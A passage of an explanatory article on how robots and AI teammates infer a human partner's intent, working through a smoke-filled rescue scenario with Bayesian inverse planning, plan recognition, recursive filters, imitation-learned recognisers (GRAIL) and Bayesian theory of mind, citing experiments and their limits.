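# Intent inference and common ground between people and AI teammates

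## What does it mean for a machine to infer a partner's intent?

Intent inference means estimating what a person is trying to achieve, and why, from their actions, words and circumstances. Engineers build it into robots, cockpit software and digital assistants so that a machine can help before anyone tells it to. Researchers also call it intent recognition, goal recognition or plan recognition, terms that differ slightly in what the machine estimates. Intent inference is tied to common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners think they share while they work together. Without some common ground, a machine has little to base its estimate on, and the person has little reason to rely on it.

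A rescuer and a robot are in a building full of smoke. At a junction, the rescuer turns left without speaking. The left corridor leads to a bedroom where, according to a caller, a man is lying on the floor. It also leads, by a roundabout route, to an electrical cabinet that may be feeding the fire. The robot can fetch a stretcher from the entrance or cut the power at the main switch, but it can't do both at once.

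The turn is an *action*, which the robot's camera picks up directly. The rescuer's *plan* is the sequence of actions she has in mind, which is to go along the corridor, through the second door, and back out with the man. Her *goal* is the outcome the plan is meant to achieve, which is the man outside and alive. Her *intent* is the goal she has committed to, together with her reasons (she believes he is still breathing), the plan, and the limits she accepts, such as turning back when the alarm on her air cylinder sounds.

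All of this could be wrong. She may be heading for the cabinet, in which case she wants the power off before she gets there, and a stretcher will block the corridor behind her. Most actions can serve several goals, as *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* points out, so a single action seldom settles which goal a person has, and a sequence of actions is better evidence.

### Commands, movements and preferences

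A robot can obey a command without inferring the intent behind it. If the rescuer had asked for the stretcher, a robot could have brought it without knowing why, and would have kept bringing it even after the man got up and walked out. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the difference between obeying and understanding intent to what soldiers call disciplined initiative. A commander's intent is a short written statement of what counts as success, which lets a subordinate depart from the plan when the situation changes and still serve its purpose.

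People also find it hard to infer a partner's intent. Holder recounts a field experiment by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders with a statement of intent. Their company commanders then unexpectedly found that the mission had become impossible or that they had finished it early. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of 32 responses as matching what they had meant, and 6 of those 17 were not very good matches. How long the two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Thirty-two responses give only a rough rate, but they suggest that trained human deputies infer intent less reliably than one might assume.

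Predicting movement requires less than inferring intent. A robot that forecasts where the rescuer will be in two seconds can keep out of her way without any view about the man or the cabinet. In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) treat the two as separate branches of research, with a third for estimating features of the person such as fatigue or trust in the robot. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, since some systems infer the goal first and derive the path from it, while others classify the motion first and work back to the goal. The branches do differ in how researchers can judge success. They can check a forecast path against the path the person took, but they cannot observe an intention and have no agreed definition of one.

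Lasting preferences are also different from intentions. Over many fires, the robot might learn that this rescuer likes equipment set down on her left, a preference that will outlast tonight's rescue. Hoffman and colleagues exclude preference learning from their survey, along with exoskeletons and self-driving cars. Their survey focuses on roughly three years of work in which people and (mostly physical) robots share a task. They acknowledge that learning preferences involves some inference of intention, and a few of the systems they describe do learn preferences.

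Even within those bounds, Hoffman and colleagues found that "intention" could mean a strategy, a choice of object or a preference, depending on the paper. In most of the systems, it means one of several goals, a point in space, or one of a handful of strategies. One system, by Tsitos and colleagues, learned from 400 recorded reaches to predict which of four positions a hand was heading for. That is useful on an assembly bench, but it is a much simpler task than working out why someone turned left. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a robot "infers intent" unless they know which options it was choosing between.

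### Whether the person is acting for the observer

Inferring intent also depends heavily on whether the rescuer means the robot to understand her actions. In 1981, as *A New Model of Plan Recognition* recounts, Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished *keyhole recognition*, in which the machine watches someone going about their business, from *intended recognition*, in which the person acts so that the machine will understand. A rescuer who turns left because the man is there gives the robot a keyhole observation. If she first stops and sweeps her torch twice across the bedroom door, that is a case of intended recognition, because the gesture has hardly any use except to inform the robot.

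*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) extends the keyhole case to include people who know about the observer but do not care. It also adds a hostile case, obstructed recognition, in which the person tries to thwart the observer. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) covers the acting agent, describing how it can choose a plan that makes its goal clear to a friend or hides it from an enemy.

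*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, reports that the vast majority of plan-recognition methods assumed the person was unaware of the machine (the "keyhole" case). That assumption fits a teammate badly. A rescuer who knows that the robot is behind her will probably signal when she needs something unusual, so her silence may mean that she expects the stretcher as usual. A method built for the keyhole case can't use her silence as evidence in this way.

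### Intent as choice with commitment

The best reason to infer a partner's intent, and not just their goal, comes from philosophy. One tradition held that to intend something is to want it and to have suitable beliefs about getting it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that this leaves out planning. People settle in advance on what they will do, sometimes choosing between options that attract them equally, and this lets them coordinate their own later actions with one another and with other people's actions.

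Unlike wants, intentions have to be consistent with each other to be rational. Bratman may want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. Similarly, the rescuer may want both to reach the man and to deal with the cabinet, but if she has air for only one of them, she can intend only one. A partner who knows which one she intends can start planning around it, which would not be possible from knowing only what she wants.

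Bratman describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, aiming at a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. He hits the first through skill, and surely does so intentionally. Yet Bratman argues that he cannot have intended to hit it, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the second, and the two intentions conflict. So a person can try hard to do something without having settled on doing it. A rescuer who shoves at two jammed doors in turn may need only one to open, and a robot that took the first shove as a commitment to that door might clear the wrong corridor.

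Plans in this sense are also typically sketchy at first, and people fill in the steps when the time comes, according to the summary of Bratman's view in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. Once a person adopts a plan, it governs what they do next, and they need a special reason to give it up.

What counts as such a reason? Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to say exactly, in a formal logic meant partly as a specification for artificial agents. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. In the version that Cohen and Galescu (2023), in *Eva*, use to run a working dialogue system, person X has a persistent goal P, held for reason Q, or pgoal(X, P, Q) for short, when three conditions hold together:

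1. G(◊P)
2. ¬B(P)
3. G(◊P) stays in force at least until one of these is true: B(P), B(□¬P), ¬B(Q)

Here G marks what X has chosen and B what X believes, while ¬ means "not", ◊ means "eventually" and □ means "always". In words: X has chosen that P should come about, does not believe that it has come about yet, and will not drop it before coming to believe that P is achieved, or coming to believe that P is impossible, or ceasing to believe Q. To intend an action is then to have a persistent goal of having done it:

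intend(X, A, Q) = pgoal(X, done(X, A), Q)

In the rescuer's case, P is the man being outside, and Q is her belief that he is in the bedroom. She will give up the goal if she gets him out, if the ceiling comes down between them, or if she hears over the radio that he has already climbed out through a window. A robot that has inferred only her goal would keep hauling the stretcher after the radio message, but one that has also inferred her reason can work out that she is no longer committed to that goal and that the cabinet is now the more likely destination.

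Cohen and Levesque also wanted agents to be able to foresee a side effect without intending it. The rescuer knows that opening the bedroom door will let smoke into the hall, but she does not want it there. The robot can help by shutting another door behind her.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) addresses several faults that Singh had found in the theory. Under the 1990 definitions, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the thing has not yet been done. A rescuer swinging an axe at a door would intend only the first blow. The paper ties each action to the outcome the agent expects from it, so the second blow is meant to deepen the cut. Singh also objected that an agent had to know every step in advance before it could fulfil an intention. The paper therefore adds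 a weaker kind of intention that requires only a partial plan, which is closer to Bratman's view. Both repairs seem right for a robot observing a partner, which should look for the outcome the partner expects from an action and should not assume that the partner has a complete plan.

Some evidence from people suggests that the reasons matter in practice. Holder describes an experiment in which Winner and colleagues compared statements of intent that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that gave the priorities for choosing among them, such as how to weigh risk and cost. Giving priorities produced better shared interpretation and more adaptability.

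By this standard, the "intents" in ordinary chatbots barely count as intents. Cohen and Galescu complain that the term usually means an action the user supposedly wants the system to perform, plus some blanks to fill in. Their system, Eva, treats a question about whether any vaccination centres are nearby as part of a plan to get vaccinated, so it gives the route without being asked.

### What the partners share

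A camera can't show any of these layers, so the robot has to work with probabilities. Before the rescuer turns, the robot gives each goal a probability, called the *prior*, based on the emergency call, the floor plan and what rescuers usually do first. After the turn, it revises each probability to get the *posterior*. Suppose the man and the cabinet each started at 50%. The left-hand corridor is the natural way to the bedroom but a detour to the cabinet, so the posterior might be 80% for the man and 20% for the cabinet. Bayes's rule determines the size of the shift. Hoffman and colleagues caution that such methods are sensitive to the prior one assumes. If the robot's floor plan is out of date, the 80% estimate is based on the wrong layout.

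Part of what is missing here is being a team at all. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts drivers in a convoy, who are a team, with drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate through signs and rules but are not. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) states the extra requirement that team members must be aware of the status of the joint effort and care about it. A robot that merely avoids bumping into the rescuer does not meet this requirement and is no more a teammate than another driver in ordinary traffic.

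Several terms describe what partners have in common, and writers often blur them. (To say that a robot "knows" something is shorthand for its storing the fact and acting on it. Cohen and Galescu make a similar reservation about Eva, claiming only that it behaves as though it had intentions.)

*Mutual knowledge* means that everyone in the group knows a fact. Suppose the dispatcher tells the rescuer by radio that the man is in the bedroom, and separately sends the same message to the robot. Both now know where he is, but the rescuer does not know that the robot knows. She may stop to tell it, or drag the man out herself because she does not expect a stretcher.

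A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The dispatcher comes much closer to this by announcing the man's position on an open channel while the rescuer and the robot stand side by side and each can tell that the other is receiving. The rescuer can now turn left without explaining why, because she can count on the robot to have recorded the man's position too.

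*Common ground* is looser, because it covers whatever the partners believe they share, and they can be mistaken. The rescuer moves and the robot plans its routes assuming that the way out is the way they came in, though neither has mentioned it. Among Shattuck's officers, some battalion and company commanders turned out to disagree about what "delay" meant, and their decisions suffered for it.

*Grounding* is the use of signals, checks and repairs to add to common ground and keep it correct. The rescuer calls out "second door", the robot lights up the door it has marked as second, and she shouts that it has counted a cupboard as a door. This exchange takes perhaps three seconds, which is long enough to matter in a fire.

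*Shared mental models* are matching understandings of the order of the work, who does each part, and what the equipment can do. The rescuer and the robot have one if both would predict that, once she finds a casualty, she checks his breathing while the robot fetches the stretcher. Their models can match without either partner having any evidence that they do, which is why a shared model is not yet common ground. Holder cites an example of the benefit from work by Spiker and colleagues on Army teams. If everyone has learned the same rule for responding to an event, the team can respond without talking.

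A useful teammate, then, needs a good guess, enough shared background for the guess to be about the right building, and a sound decision about what to do with it. That decision also depends on what happens if the guess is wrong. Eva asks the user to confirm when the probability of its inferred intention is below 0.6, which is reasonable when the user may want a vaccination. The robot's 80% for the man is well above that threshold, so by the same rule it would go for the stretcher. But a late stretcher might mean a minute's delay, while a live cabinet could kill the rescuer. Even at a 20% chance that she is about to open it, cutting the power first may well be better.

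## How can a machine work out a goal from observed actions?

The robot's 80% estimate that the rescuer was going to the man did not come from a calculation. To calculate one, the robot needs the probability that she would turn left if she were going to the man, and the probability that she would turn left if she were going to the cabinet. *Inverse planning* gets both probabilities using a planner, a program that takes a goal and finds an efficient way to reach it. The robot runs the planner for each goal the rescuer might have and gives more weight to the goals for which her actual behaviour makes sense.

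A simpler building makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the rescuer comes out of a stairwell halfway along a straight corridor, with the man at the left end and a fuse box at the right end. She takes one step to the left. The robot then does the following:

1. It lists the goals she might have, here "reach the man" and "reach the fuse box".
2. It gives each goal a prior, say 0.5.
3. For each goal, it calculates the probability that someone with that goal would step left. This is the *likelihood*.
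4. It multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood.
5. It divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1. These are the posteriors.

When she takes another step, the posteriors become the new priors and the robot repeats the calculation from the likelihoods onwards.

The likelihoods are the hard part. A common way to get them is the *noisily rational* model, which assumes that people usually choose cheaper routes to their goal but sometimes do not:

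P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × C)

Here C is the lowest total cost of reaching the goal by way of that action. The state is the current situation, including where she is and which doors are open. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot calculates the right-hand side for every action available to her, then scales the results to add up to 1. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the lower-cost option. At β = 0 she moves at random, and at a very large β she only takes steps on a lowest-cost route.

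### The corridor in numbers

Suppose the man is ten steps to her left and the fuse box is ten steps to her right. If she is going to the man, a step left leaves nine more, for a total of 10, and a step right leaves eleven, for a total of 12. With β = 0.5, the weights are exp(−5) and exp(−6), so she is e (about 2.72) times as likely to step left as right, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If she is going to the fuse box, the probabilities are reversed.

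A step left is therefore 2.72 times as likely if she wants the man as it is if she wants the fuse box. Starting from an even prior, the robot's posterior for the man rises to 0.73. The length of the corridor drops out of the calculation, because only the two extra steps matter. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × exp(2β × net steps to the left)

Three steps to the left multiply the odds in favour of the man by e³, or about 20, which raises his probability from 0.5 to about 0.95. If the emergency call had made the fuse box the more likely destination, with a prior of only 0.2 for the man, the same three steps would raise his probability to about 0.83. The robot would then need to see two steps before it favoured the man.

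These results depend heavily on β. With β = 2, a single step left multiplies the odds by about 55 and raises an even prior to 0.98. But if the smoke is thick and the rescuer moves as the model with β = 0.5 describes, she sets off the wrong way about 27% of the time. A robot that assumed β = 2 would then report 98% confidence after her first step but be right only about 73% of the time. Overestimating the person's reliability therefore makes the robot overconfident, while underestimating it makes the robot slow to infer the goal because it discounts good evidence as noise.

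Engineers can't look up the right value of β. β multiplies a cost, so its size depends on whether the robot measures cost in steps, metres or seconds, and a value fitted on one task means little on another.

Even with a well-chosen β, the 0.95 is probably too high. The calculation treats each step as a separate choice, but a rescuer who has misread the sign in the stairwell will walk the wrong way for some time. Her second and third steps result from the same mistake, so they add little evidence about her goal.

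### From plan libraries to planners

In a corridor, the robot can work out costs by counting steps. Most tasks involve many more actions, each possible only under certain conditions. An older approach uses a *plan library* instead of costs. Experts write down the ways to achieve each goal, and the program searches for entries that match the observed actions. The entry for rescuing a casualty might be to find him, check his breathing, fetch the stretcher and carry him out.

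A machine that uses a plan library can only recognise the plans someone put into it. It also has trouble with a person who pursues two goals at once, such as a rescuer who looks for the man while working her way towards the fuse box. She mixes the steps of the two plans, and it's often unclear how to combine the two library entries into one plan.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a description of the domain. The description lists the possible actions, what each requires and what each changes, and a planner constructs the plans from it. A goal that combines two others needs no special treatment, because the planner looks for a plan that achieves both. In this first version, a goal remained a candidate only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations, so one wasted step could eliminate the person's actual goal.

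A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, dealt with this by ranking the goals instead. For each goal G and observed actions O, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs, Δ, sets the likelihood:

Δ = cost(G, including O) − cost(G, not including O)

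P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × Δ)

Plans that do not fit the observations can also help identify the goal. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with a grid on which an agent moves only up, down or sideways. Three goals lie above the agent, one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. The agent's first move is up. That move is on a shortest path to each goal, so comparing it only with the best possible plan would not distinguish between them. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could have started sideways without lengthening its path. Only an agent heading for the goal straight ahead would have needed a longer path to avoid moving up first, so the move is better evidence for that goal.

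In the corridor, every route to the man includes the step left, so the step has a likelihood of 1 if he is the goal. If the fuse box is the goal, a plan that includes the step costs 2 more than one that does not, so with β = 0.5 the step's likelihood is 0.27. The posterior probability that the man is the goal is 0.79 after one step and about 0.95 after three. The 0.79 is slightly higher than the earlier 0.73 because this method compares whole plans, and every plan that reaches the man includes going left.

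Ramírez and Geffner also give an example in which an agent on an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals wanders to goal E by a route that is not the shortest to any of them. The 2009 method would have rejected all six goals. The newer one ranks A, B and C as most likely for the first three steps, then C and D after the seventh, and E alone after the eleventh. It eventually identifies the correct goal, but a partner waiting for help might have needed the answer much sooner.

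The tests covered six kinds of problem, including a blocks puzzle, a delivery network, computer break-ins and kitchen tasks. In each trial, a program generated a plan for a hidden goal and revealed part of it. The method runs a planner twice for each candidate goal, which can be slow. In the blocks puzzle, the goal was to spell one of 20 possible words. With half the actions visible, an optimal planner always put the right word among the most likely ones but took nearly 24 minutes on average. A quick planner that accepted the first plan it found took 53 seconds but succeeded only 54% of the time.

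The quick planner did much better on the break-ins. It compared 15 goals in four to six seconds, and the hacker's real goal was always among those it rated most likely. These times come from a 2010 computer, and a current one would be faster. The number of planner runs still grows with the number of goals, and each new observation changes the planning problem.

Programs generated all the behaviour, so the accuracy figures are little evidence of how well the method works on people. The method also assumes that every action has a certain outcome and that both the agent and the observer know the full starting situation, which is seldom true in a burning building. It also considers only the most efficient plan of each kind. Suppose four equally efficient routes lead to the fuse box and the rescuer's movements fit only one of them. If the fuse box is her goal, she should be three times as likely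 to take one of the other routes, but the method treats the two possibilities as equally likely. In a building with many equivalent corridors, this would make some goals look better supported than they are.

### How closely the model matches people's own guesses

If rescuers infer each other's goals in roughly this way, the robot's guesses will at least seem natural to a human partner. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way by showing them animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told viewers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C, and paused the film to ask how likely each place was to be its goal.

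Baker and colleagues compared the answers with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, as in the corridor calculation. The second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed for a stop (a *subgoal*) on the way to the final goal. The fourth was a crude rule that used only the most recent movement and picked whatever the dot was moving towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people judged the goal while the alien was still moving. In the second, another 16 saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which way the alien would go from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's output and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

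| Model | Judging as it moves | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive beside the 0.96 at the bottom of the same column. On most trials all the models gave similar answers, since a dot that heads steadily for A is probably going to A. The difference came from a few cases. In some mazes, a wall between the dot and the goals had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though its latest movements fitted both equally well. They seem to have reasoned that a dot bound for B would have used the gap. The crude rule doesn't take the detour into account, so it rated A and B about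 the same.

Subgoals mattered when people had to generalise. If the dot detoured to the same spot from several starting points, viewers concluded that reaching that spot was a subgoal and expected the dot to go there again. The model that let goals change treated each detour as a change of goal, so it had no basis for predicting the next one.

The experiments also show that β is hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2, although both described the same dots. The fixed-goal model could only treat detours as noise, while the changing-goal model could explain some of them as changes of goal and so treat the dot as more reliable. A low fitted β may therefore mean that the person is erratic, or only that the model represents goals too simply for what the person is doing. For example, if a robot's model doesn't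 include a rescuer's real goal, it will tend to rate her as unreliable.

This evidence is limited because the viewers were few and came from one university's pool of volunteers, and the mazes were very simple. The experimenters drew the paths, so nobody in the films had a goal. The results show that inverse planning reproduces people's guesses, which is useful for a teammate whose guesses should not surprise anyone. They don't show that the guesses would be correct about a real person.

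### Combining cues when the goal may change

A robot usually has more evidence than a person's footsteps, and the person may change goals. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) accounts for both in a method for robot arms that people steer with a joystick. The arm infers which object the user is reaching for and takes over part of the movement. The method is a *recursive filter*, which updates the previous posterior at each moment without reprocessing the whole history.

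new P(g) ∝ P(cue 1 | g) × P(cue 2 | g) × … × Σ P(g | g′) × old P(g′)

The sum at the end runs over every goal g′ the person might have had a moment ago. Jain and Argall set a 0.1 chance that the goal changes at each update and divided it equally among the other goals.

To see the effect in the corridor, suppose the rescuer takes three steps left, hears something on the radio, and takes three steps back to the right. With β = 0.5 and an even prior, the posterior for the man changes as follows.

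| Latest step | Goal cannot change | 0.1 chance of change per step |
|---|---|---|
| First left | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Second left | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Third left | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| First right | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Second right | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Third right | 0.50 | 0.19 |

After two steps back, the filter rates the fuse box as the more likely goal, while the fixed-goal calculation still gives the man a probability of 73%. But in a longer corridor, the filter's posterior for the man never rises above about 0.94, no matter how far left she walks, because she might always have just changed her mind.

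The filter multiplies in the likelihood of each new cue. Suppose the rescuer sweeps her torch to the left as she takes her first step, and that she is three times as likely to do this when going to the man. The step and the sweep together multiply the odds by about 8, which takes an even prior to 0.89. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the cues are independent given the goal. If she points the torch left because she is walking left, the robot has counted the same evidence twice.

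Jain and Argall make the same independence assumption about their two cues. One cue is how close the robot's hand is to each object. The other is how well the user's joystick command agrees with the direction that the robot's own controller would choose for that object. The assumption looks doubtful here too, because pushing the stick towards a cup also brings the hand closer to it. Jain and Argall used the noisily rational model for the joystick and fitted β to data from a pilot experiment, which gave 0.045. This value can't be compared directly with the corridor's 0.5 because the costs are in different units.

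Jain and Argall tested the method with 12 able-bodied novices, who first watched the arm replay 30 movements that an expert had steered, in scenes with two to four objects, and called out which object it was heading for. The novices found this hard. The filter with both cues named the right object, with reasonable confidence, more of the time than the novices did. The novices said "not sure" more readily than the filter did, which Jain and Argall consider sensible because help towards the wrong object is often worse than no help.

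The novices then steered the arm themselves while four methods estimated their goals. One method used only the current distance to each object, and it was by far the slowest to reach a confident answer. The *memory-based* method compared the whole path so far with the most direct path to each object, but assumed that the goal stayed the same. The other two methods were versions of the filter, one using distance alone and the other using both cues.

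Jain and Argall conclude that the filter with both cues outperformed existing methods, but their results are more mixed. The memory-based method was right more of the time when users kept to one goal, and the two-cue filter was right more of the time when they switched, though neither difference was statistically significant. The memory-based method was also generally the earliest to settle on the right goal. The two-cue filter's clear advantage was in its probabilities after a switch, when the memory-based method often kept giving the old goal a high probability, much as in the fixed-goal column of the corridor table.

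Users finished their tasks faster and changed the joystick's control mode less often with either version of the filter than without help. They were fastest with the two-cue version. But according to Jain and Argall's description, everyone worked without help first, then with the one-cue filter, then with the two-cue filter. None of them had used a robot arm before, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Jain and Argall also did not test the memory-based method with assistance switched on, so it is unclear whether the filter's better handling of changes makes up for its later start.

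### Learning the person's habits from examples

Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes but handles habits much less well. Suppose that fire crews train to search along the left-hand wall, so a rescuer heading for the fuse box steps left 60% of the time and one heading for the man does so 90% of the time. Starting from an even prior, a first step left should raise the probability that the rescuer is heading for the man to 0.60, but the corridor model gives 0.73. Lowering β might correct that number, but it would also weaken the evidence from a step right. That step is unusually informative because it breaks the habit, and it should make the fuse box four times as likely as the man to be the goal.

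Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) offer a way to learn such habits from examples in *GRAIL* (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning). In their illustration, a person walks either to a grocery or to work. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but this person always takes the one through the park to the north. If the person sets off east, a recogniser that assumes efficient behaviour treats both destinations as equally likely, while anyone who has watched the earlier walks would conclude that the person is going to work.

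GRAIL needs a set of recorded examples for each possible goal, which it uses to train one *policy* per goal. A policy is a program that takes the current state and outputs what a person with that goal would do next. When a new person starts moving, GRAIL compares each observed action with the action each policy would have produced, averages the squared differences, and picks the goal with the smallest average. It does no planning at this stage.

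The policies can be trained in several ways, and Elhadad and colleagues tried three. The simplest, *behavioural cloning*, trains a policy directly on pairs of states and actions from the recordings. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, also train the policy in a simulator until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the recordings.

In a test resembling the park example, on a small grid with two goals, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly after seeing between 20% and 40% of the path. The comparison program, GRAQL, did no better than guessing. It learns an efficient way to reach each goal by trial and error, so it could not learn the habit. The test shows that GRAIL can pick up a habit, but Elhadad and colleagues designed both the habit and the layout so that a recogniser that assumes efficiency would fail.

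They also added pointless turns on the spot before each action. The results below are F1 scores for six possible goals with 30% of the path visible. F1 combines how often the program is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1.

| Recogniser | Paths with pointless turns | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| GRAQL | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| GRAIL, behavioural cloning | 0.84 | 0.79 |
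| GRAIL, GAIL | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GRAIL, AIRL | 0.77 | 0.89 |

In this setting, behavioural cloning did best on the awkward paths but lost to GRAQL on the shortest paths, at every number of goals and level of visibility tested. A program that assumes people behave efficiently has an advantage when they really do. With six goals and only 10% of the awkward paths visible, no version scored above 0.5, so a program that learns from examples still needs to see enough of the behaviour.

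Behavioural cloning needed seven examples per goal on the grid, and about five seconds of training for each goal. For a simulated robot arm, Elhadad and colleagues used 150 examples per goal. Each grid example was a recording of someone pursuing a known goal in that same grid. A rescue robot entering an unfamiliar building has no recordings of people walking to that building's fuse box, while a planner needs only the floor plan. GRAIL's experiments did not cover moves to new environments, and all of them took place in simulation, with artificial habits and errors.

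Once trained, GRAIL scores a path with a few passes through its networks, which is faster than Ramírez and Geffner's method of calling a planner twice for every goal. A filter like Jain and Argall's is also fast if it can judge each action with little computation. Adding a goal to GRAIL requires collecting new examples and training another policy, while a planner needs only a description of the new goal.

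Explanations are easier to get from the planning methods. Hoffman and colleagues note that Bayesian models have explicit probabilities that people can inspect, while neural networks make fewer assumptions and are often more accurate but are hard or impossible to interpret. The rescuer could check an explanation from a planner, for example, that going left would have added two steps to her route if she had wanted the fuse box. GRAIL's output can show that her movements resemble the recordings for one goal more than those for another, but not why.

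Its scores are also not probabilities, so the robot can't directly combine them with a prior from the emergency call or compare them with a probability threshold for acting. A formula like the noisily rational one could convert them, but someone would have to choose a scaling constant, which raises the same difficulty as choosing β.

GRAIL's approach seems better for a robot that works beside the same people at the same bench every day, because recordings are easy to collect and habits are likely to matter. Planning from the floor plan is more practical in a building the robot has never entered, with a cautious β and some allowance for a change of goal. Both approaches choose from a list of goals written in advance, and the planning methods described here also assume that the rescuer's picture of the building is correct.

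## What if the person is mistaken, changes course or wants something unforeseen?

Suppose the rescuer studied the floor plan upside down. She wants to turn off the power and thinks the fuse box is at the left end of the corridor, so she sets off left without hesitating. The robot has the map the right way up, so it counts every step as evidence that she is going to the man. After three steps, it puts the probability of that goal at 0.95 and goes to fetch a stretcher.

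### When the person has the facts wrong

The robot's mistake was to measure the routes on its own map, when her behaviour depends on how long she thinks they are. To correct this, the robot can pair each possible goal with a possible belief about the building, and run the planner on the map she would have in mind if she held that belief. It then updates the probability of each pair by the same rule as before. The table assumes an even prior on the two goals, a 20% chance that she has the two ends of the corridor swapped, and β = 0.5.

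| Her goal | Where she thinks the man is | Prior | After one step left | After three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Left (correct) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Man | Right | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fuse box | Left (correct) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Fuse box | Right | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

After three steps, the total probability that she is going to the man is 0.77, well below 0.95. It can never pass 0.80, however far she walks, because a well-informed rescuer going to the man and a confused one going to the fuse box take the same steps. This limit guards against becoming overconfident, as the corridor calculation does, when several steps follow from one mistake.

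If the robot already has a good idea of her goal, it can use the same calculation to detect her mistake. Say the incident commander has just told her to cut the power, so the robot starts with a 95% probability that she wants the fuse box. After she takes three steps to the left, the probability that she wants the fuse box and has the plan upside down is about 71%. The robot can then help by telling her that the box is behind her, a response it would never reach by considering goals alone.

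Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed this kind of reasoning into a model called *Bayesian theory of mind* (BToM). It also covers what the person sees along the way:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The observer starts with a prior over the real situation S and the person's initial beliefs B₀ and desires D. The next factor is the probability that someone in situation S would have the view V. The third is the probability that V would change B₀ into B₁, and the last is the probability that someone with beliefs B₁ and desires D would take action A.

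In their example, a hungry student leaves his office. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit the campus, which has two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot. The Lebanese truck is there, and he goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find that truck round the corner. A method that only compares routes to the trucks present could not produce that answer.

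In one experiment, 16 people watched 73 films of this kind and rated what the student wanted and what he had believed at the start. In another, 176 people knew which food carts someone preferred and had to work out from that person's path where the carts stood. The table shows how well each model's output correlated with people's average answers.

| Model | What he wanted | What he believed | Where the carts were |
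|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only cues from his motion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Assuming that the student knew everything also worsened the estimate of what he wanted, so even a robot that only needs to infer goals has a reason to model beliefs. The motion-cue model did about as well as BToM on beliefs, but its ten weights had to be fitted to the viewers' answers, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. The cart experiment suggests another use for modeling beliefs. If a rescuer looks into a room and turns away, the robot can infer that the man probably isn't there.

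Joint inference can take a lot of computation. Ten goals and ten yes-or-no facts that she might have wrong make 10,240 combinations, and each needs a plan that allows for what she would discover on the way. Baker and colleagues evaluated every combination and accept that this could become intractable in more complex settings. They also assumed that people notice everything in their line of sight, which is optimistic in smoke. Someone also has to choose the prior probability of each mistake. If the robot put the chance of a swapped map at 40%, her steps alone could never make it more than 60% sure that the man was her goal.

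### When the person plans only a few steps ahead

A person can have all the facts and still not think them through. Suppose two locked doors stand between the rescuer and the man, and each key works only once. The rescuer picks up one key, opens the first door, reaches the second, and has to go back for another key.

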